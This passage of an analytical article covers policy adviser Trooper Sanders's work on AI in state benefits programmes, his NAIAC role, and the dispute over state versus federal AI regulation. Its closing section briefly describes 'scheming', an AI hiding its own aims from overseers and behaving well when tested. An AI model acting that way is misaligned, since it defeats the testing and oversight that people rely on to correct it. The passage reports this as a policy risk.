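Some evidence points away from blind trust. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. This is only partly reassuring, since a caseworker who ignores a correct warning also leaves a family with the wrong payment.

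People working without AI also get many benefits questions wrong. In a randomised trial by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (*LLMs in social services*, 2026), nonprofit caseworkers without a chatbot answered only 49% of questions about benefits correctly. The researchers varied the accuracy of the chatbot's advice from 53% to 100%, and accurate advice helped. Current models still make plenty of mistakes on this subject. In October, the best score on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI helps people navigate SNAP, was about 77%. The two percentages are not comparable because the questions differ, but neither gives much reason to let a caseworker or a model decide alone.

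This research concerns human review in general and was not a reply to Sanders. His call to involve workers early answers part of the objection. A caseworker who had seen Robodebt's design would probably have pointed out that casual workers don't earn the same amount every fortnight. Early involvement can remove a bad rule before it affects anyone, but it does much less for a reviewer with a hundred flagged cases to finish by Friday, who needs time and the authority to disagree. The agency also needs to measure how often reviewers catch planted or known errors. Sanders's article doesn't go into that detail.

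### AI in state benefits systems in 2026

States now have a strong financial reason to use AI. Under a federal law passed in 2025, most states whose SNAP payment error rate is 6% or more will have to pay between 5% and 15% of the cost of benefits, starting in October 2027. The federal government used to pay the full cost. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the national error rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, and that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that flags possible problems in SNAP cases.

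Some states also have chatbots that answer Medicaid questions, and Florida's legislators budgeted for an AI system to check SNAP eligibility, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on unemployment claims. Stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks start in 2027, and states are giving some of the extra work to AI.

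AI with human review could work well for reducing SNAP payment errors. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated a system in which a language model reads each case file and flags specific discrepancies for an experienced reviewer to check before the state pays. The study compared this with a statistical model that picks out risky cases but doesn't show the reviewer where to look. Using that model alone cost about seven times as much as combining it with AI flags.

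Those savings depend on Chohlas-Wood's assumptions that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors they checked, which together would fix 64% of visible errors. The savings remained when he varied the assumptions, but a simulation can't establish how reviewers will behave when they are tired. AI also can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

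The SNAP error rate counts both overpayments and underpayments, but it comes from a sample of households that receive benefits, so it misses families that a state wrongly turns away. This gives states an incentive to demand more proof from everyone, which could lower the error rate but would also lead some eligible people to give up. Sanders's two-sided idea of integrity would require states to count those people as well.

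Reported safeguards are patchy. Spatola writes that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building rules that include lists of AI systems in use, impact assessments and human review. But Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) rated the 50 states and Washington, D.C., and put 29 in its lowest category for measuring what their AI achieves and none in its highest. West Virginia and Florida were in the lowest category at every stage. For pilot projects, that category describes human review requirements as "absent or purely reactive". The ratings rest mainly on public documents, so these states may have unpublished safeguards.

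Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care under Medicaid, and thousands of residents lost hours. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state over it, told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked. Amanda Renteria, Code for America's chief executive, recommends trying new systems in small counties first and watching for sudden drops in the number of people who qualify. Such a drop can reveal a faulty system even if reviewers have approved every individual case.

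## Advising the federal government and the states on AI

Sanders was still running BDT when he joined the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC). Congress had created the committee through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to advise the president and the White House office that coordinates federal work on AI.

In April 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce chose the first 27 members from public nominations. They were volunteers serving three-year terms and could serve a second. Twelve worked for technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic. The others came from universities, trade bodies, nonprofits and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.

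NAIAC could only recommend policies. It had no power to write rules or spend money on programmes, and the president was free to ignore its advice.

At its first meeting, on 4 May 2022, the committee set up five working groups. MeriTalk reported that Sanders became chair of the one on workforce support and opportunity. According to his AAA-ICDR Foundation biography, he co-chaired it, so he may have shared the job later. The agenda for a September 2024 meeting (NAIAC, 2024) lists him and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO as moderators of a panel on how workers could get through the change to AI.

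### What the workforce group proposed

The committee's first annual report, NAIAC (2023), recommended 24 actions, six of them under the workforce heading. One was to modernise the Labor Department's data on jobs. The other five were about staffing the government or attracting skilled immigrants. They included a Digital Service Academy, a degree-granting university modelled on the military academies, to train civil servants in technology. The report offered much less to private-sector workers whose jobs AI might replace.

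The report presented the committee's consensus and stated that it might not reflect any one member's complete opinion. Sanders therefore shouldn't get personal credit for its proposals, including those from his own group, or for its statement that people should always have a recourse, such as human intervention, when software makes decisions about them. He made a similar argument under his own name three months later, but the report also carried the names of 25 other members.

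The group's later work focused more on ordinary workers. NAIAC's *National Campaign on Lifelong AI Career Success* (2023) called for a campaign to help older workers into technology jobs, especially veterans, military spouses and caregivers. The campaign would build on Joining Forces and other programmes, and seek "measurable commitments" from employers on hiring and training. The proposal clearly overlaps with Sanders's work for Michelle Obama, though the paper names no author. Asking for measurable commitments improved on the pledges companies made when Joining Forces began, which were hard to check.

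By February 2024 the group wanted support for workers to focus less on teaching them to use AI and more on a "just transition" as their jobs changed. It also planned work on worker protections and on better ways to measure what people produce when they use AI, according to NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024).

The minutes of that meeting record little from Sanders himself. Another member, Reggie Townsend, reminded colleagues of Sanders's call for "a compelling vision" of AI's future and urged them to imagine a society that benefits from AI, not just one that stays safe from it. When the committee discussed AI in scientific research, Sanders asked it to include the social sciences. He also voted to approve, subject to edits, a plan of work on AI in law enforcement and three proposals to make federal law enforcement agencies disclose more about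 the AI they use. Almost everyone present voted the same way, so those votes reveal little about his views.

The group had asked the public for ideas, and IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers, suggested expanding unemployment insurance so that firms would bear part of the cost when AI displaced their workers. The workforce proposals in NAIAC (2025), the committee's advice to the new Trump administration, were more modest. They included a summit of federal, state and local leaders on "AI and American prosperity" within a year, and training and public assistance that displaced workers could use easily.

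The second proposal applied BDT's approach to job losses from AI. Someone who loses a job may need food aid and health insurance before they can consider retraining, and a slow application delays their return to work. At the meeting where the advice was approved, Sanders said that "every bit of friction and inconvenience and frustration" could hold people back, according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump*.

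### What the government adopted

In 2024 the committee listed eight recommendations that it said President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had put into practice (NAIAC, 2024). Two of them, recruiting AI specialists into government and modernising immigration routes for them, came from the workforce part of the first report. The list doesn't include the proposal on jobs data.

NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) pairs each of the committee's proposals with a passage of the order, though some pairs match only loosely. The committee had asked for a Digital Service Academy, but the order told officials to work out where agencies most needed AI talent and how to hire it faster. The committee had also complained about the annual limit of 65,000 H-1B work visas, plus 20,000 for people with graduate degrees. Only Congress can raise that limit, so the order told the Department of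 Homeland Security to review other immigration routes for experts.

The closest match was a proposal from outside the workforce section that agencies should have chief AI officers, which the order required. Even this match doesn't prove that the committee's advice led to the requirement.

Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office (Center Forward, 2026), but his budget office later told agencies to keep their chief AI officers.

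The committee tried to win over the new president. Its draft advice wrongly said that Trump had signed the law creating the committee in December 2019. He vetoed the bill a year after that date. Members approved the advice in January 2025, but by then some links on the committee's web page led to the White House site instead of the committee's own material. NIST, the federal standards agency that ran the committee's meetings, keeps a list, *NAIAC* (2025), that preserves copies of most of the committee's papers as they stood on 21 January. The proceedings of the September 2024 workers' panel are available only on request.

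No later meeting or report appears to be public. The first members' terms ended in spring 2025, and Sanders's biography says he completed his. It is unclear whether anyone replaced them.

### Predawn.ai and the State AI Safety Roundtable

The same biography calls Sanders the founder of Predawn.ai, "an AI and society advisory practice", but doesn't give its founding date or name its clients.

By April 2026 he was also president of the State AI Safety Roundtable. His author page at Tech Policy Press describes it as a nonprofit that helps civil society groups, government leaders and their allies advance AI safety in the states. There appears to be no public record of the Roundtable's founding date, funders or work.

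It would be useful to know who funds it, because funding has become part of the argument over state AI laws. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) used the staffing and financial ties of two other nonprofits, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, to question their campaigns in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Another group, the Washington-based Americans for Responsible Innovation, announced a team to work on AI policy in all 50 states, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026).

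### The whole-of-state approach

Sanders (2026) makes his case for state action in *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI*. He cites one poll in which 66% of registered voters were concerned about AI, and another in which only one American in ten felt they had a great deal of control over whether AI was used in their lives, while more than six in ten wanted more control. He argues that AI can't succeed commercially without public trust, and that people won't trust it until they know it is safe and can hold its makers to account.

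The polls don't fully support that step. They measure worry and a wish for control, but people often use products that worry them, especially when an employer or school chose the product. The case for protecting people from harm doesn't depend on whether AI companies would lose customers without it.

Sanders is more persuasive when he argues that states already regulate many of the fields AI companies hope to enter, including health care, schools, insurance and professional licensing. He notes that twenty-two states are the main regulators of workplace safety, so a company selling AI to run factory machines in those states has to satisfy state inspectors. States also administer Medicaid, which accounts for about a fifth of national health spending. State education departments and local school boards decide which products reach classrooms.

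He doesn't mention the limits of these powers. In the other states, the federal government is the main regulator of workplace safety. Federal Medicaid funding comes with federal rules, so a state can't attach whatever conditions it likes to that money.

Sanders wants states to use all of these powers together, which he calls a "whole-of-state approach". Legislatures would still pass laws, but he gives two reasons for not relying on them alone. Technology can change before a law takes effect, and proof of harm may come too late for a new law to prevent it. Other tools are quicker:

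- An agency can issue guidance, or its head can give a speech, to tell companies what it expects.
- A governor can issue an executive order.
- An attorney general or insurance commissioner can investigate companies, enforce existing law or call companies to a meeting.
- A state can set conditions on what it buys and where it invests.
- Several states can act together, through a formal compact or an understanding between governors.

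A company that ignored a mild measure would give the state grounds for a tougher one. That threat matters because a speech alone doesn't oblige anyone to act.

Attorneys general had begun using their power to bring people together before Sanders wrote. In November 2025 the attorneys general of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Utah, a Republican, announced a task force with OpenAI and Microsoft to develop safeguards, particularly for children. Regulatory Oversight's *North Carolina and Utah AGs Launch AI Task Force* (2025) reports that the task force would include a "standing forum". The companies' involvement may produce safeguards faster than a lawsuit would, but agreeing to talk does not commit them to changing their products.

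### How a purchasing rule could change a product

Sanders's example of purchasing power is an executive order by California Governor Gavin Newsom. The order was meant to help the state judge AI companies seeking its contracts on how well they deal with exploitation, illegal content, bias, and violations of civil rights and free speech. The article doesn't explain how this would affect a developer, but it could work like this.

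Suppose a state wants software to help check Medicaid renewals, and will buy only from a seller that records every recommendation the software makes, shows how often the software is wrong, and warns the state before changing the underlying AI model. The seller probably rents that model from a larger developer. It can't promise the state a warning unless the developer promises one too, so it demands that promise from the developer.

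The developer then has to decide whether the business would be profitable. Say the extra work costs $3 million and each state contract brings in $1 million before that cost. With one state, the developer would lose $2 million and would probably refuse. If five states adopted the same rule, their contracts would bring in $5 million and the developer would make $2 million. It could then offer the same records and warnings to hospitals and insurers at little extra cost.

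If the five states instead wrote five different rules, each requiring $3 million of work, serving all five would cost $15 million and bring in only $5 million, so the states would get nothing. BDT had run into a similar problem when each agency sent its data in a different format.

That makes coordination between states central to Sanders's plan, though he gives it only one sentence. He thinks it could produce "streamlined, de facto national policy". Governors can agree on common contract terms fairly easily, but formal compacts are harder because the Constitution requires Congress to consent to some of them.

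A purchasing rule also doesn't protect a teenager using a chatbot at home, and a developer could keep the safer version for government customers. Many states would struggle to interpret the test results, given how poorly Code for America rated their ability to measure what their own AI achieves.

### One national rule or many state rules

The main argument for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, is the cost of complying with several states' rules. A company that offers the same model everywhere may face different definitions, deadlines and reports in each state. A large firm can hire lawyers to deal with them, but a small one may not be able to. Another argument is that a developer that builds one product to suit California is in effect applying California's rules to people who can't vote there.

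SIIA, a software industry association, has supported giving a federal body responsibility for AI safety, partly to head off "onerous regulations and liability risk" from the states. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported by Project Liberty (2025).

That total overstates the differences for developers of the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that by October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on such models, all covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) welcomed this as "reverse federalism", in which states settle on similar safeguards while Washington works towards a national standard. Such agreement among states supports Sanders's view that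 they can make national policy between them. But Lehane treats the state laws as a route to a national standard, while Sanders wants states to keep a permanent role.

In December 2025 the Trump administration tried to stop states from regulating AI. The president signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked advisers to draft a federal law overriding many of them. The order was a serious threat to state laws, but canceling them takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so it was not a ban, as the New York state senator Gounardes (2025) called it in *Trump’s Reckless Ban on State AI Safeguards Puts Americans' Safety at Risk*. The order also called for the proposed federal law to leave states' own purchasing of AI alone, which would protect one of Sanders's main tools.

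In his article, published four months later, Sanders criticised "attempts to shove states out of the AI policy arena" and proposed that the federal government and the states share authority. He would welcome a sound, bipartisan federal law, along with waivers that let states try other approaches. He also wants the federal government to share data on AI safety with the states, few of which could test a powerful model themselves.

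He is less convincing when he writes that federal policy "will not change the fundamentals" of state power. Congress could override much state law on AI. He also doesn't directly answer the complaint about cost. Common rules among states would reduce the cost, but his plan doesn't oblige states to agree on them.

Sanders compared AI policy to the great turning points in American history in *Inside America's AI Policy Divide with Trooper Sanders*, an Age of AI podcast episode about the White House's AI framework and rival bills.

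The question was still open in December 2026. One possible compromise is a federal law that sets minimum requirements and leaves stronger state laws in place. This would come close to the shared authority Sanders asked for, but it would leave companies with much of the cost they object to. President Trump could veto any bill that Congress passed.

The dispute also doesn't follow party lines neatly. Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, all under Republican control, have pursued AI laws despite the president's opposition. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate had again offered competing views.

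Even without preemption, a state law's effect depends on how officials apply it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that how California carries out its 2025 law on powerful models will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

### How the risks he names have changed

In 2023 Sanders wrote mainly about how biased systems, lost privacy and wrongful decisions about benefits harm people who depend on public services. His 2026 article still mentions immediate harms, especially to children. It adds loss of human control, possible threats to humanity's existence and "scheming", in which an AI system pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge. He also expects systems that may be able to improve themselves.

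The meaning of "human control" has broadened as the list has grown. In 2023 it mostly meant that a caseworker could overrule a computer. It now also covers the worry that nobody could overrule or shut down a very capable system.

Sanders doesn't say that he changed his mind, and the two articles had different purposes. In the first, he advised people who run benefits agencies, for whom wrongly refused claims are a more pressing problem than scheming AI. In the second, he made a general case for AI safety as the head of an AI safety group, and he cited the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers all of these risks. In 2023 he had also mentioned weapons that choose their own targets, so he was already thinking about loss of control.

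In October 2023, while Sanders was a member, NAIAC issued a statement that concern about existential risk should not distract from existing risks and opportunities. His 2026 article is compatible with that statement because it adds the larger dangers while still addressing existing ones.

His proposals are better suited to the older risks than to scheming. An insurance commissioner can find out whether software wrongly refuses claims, and a purchasing rule can require a way to appeal. But scheming could begin while a developer trains a model, long before a hospital or school buys it, and a scheming model might behave well when a customer tests it. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are better suited to this problem because they apply to developers directly. The safety data that Sanders wants the federal government to share would also help, provided federal testers could detect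 scheming themselves.
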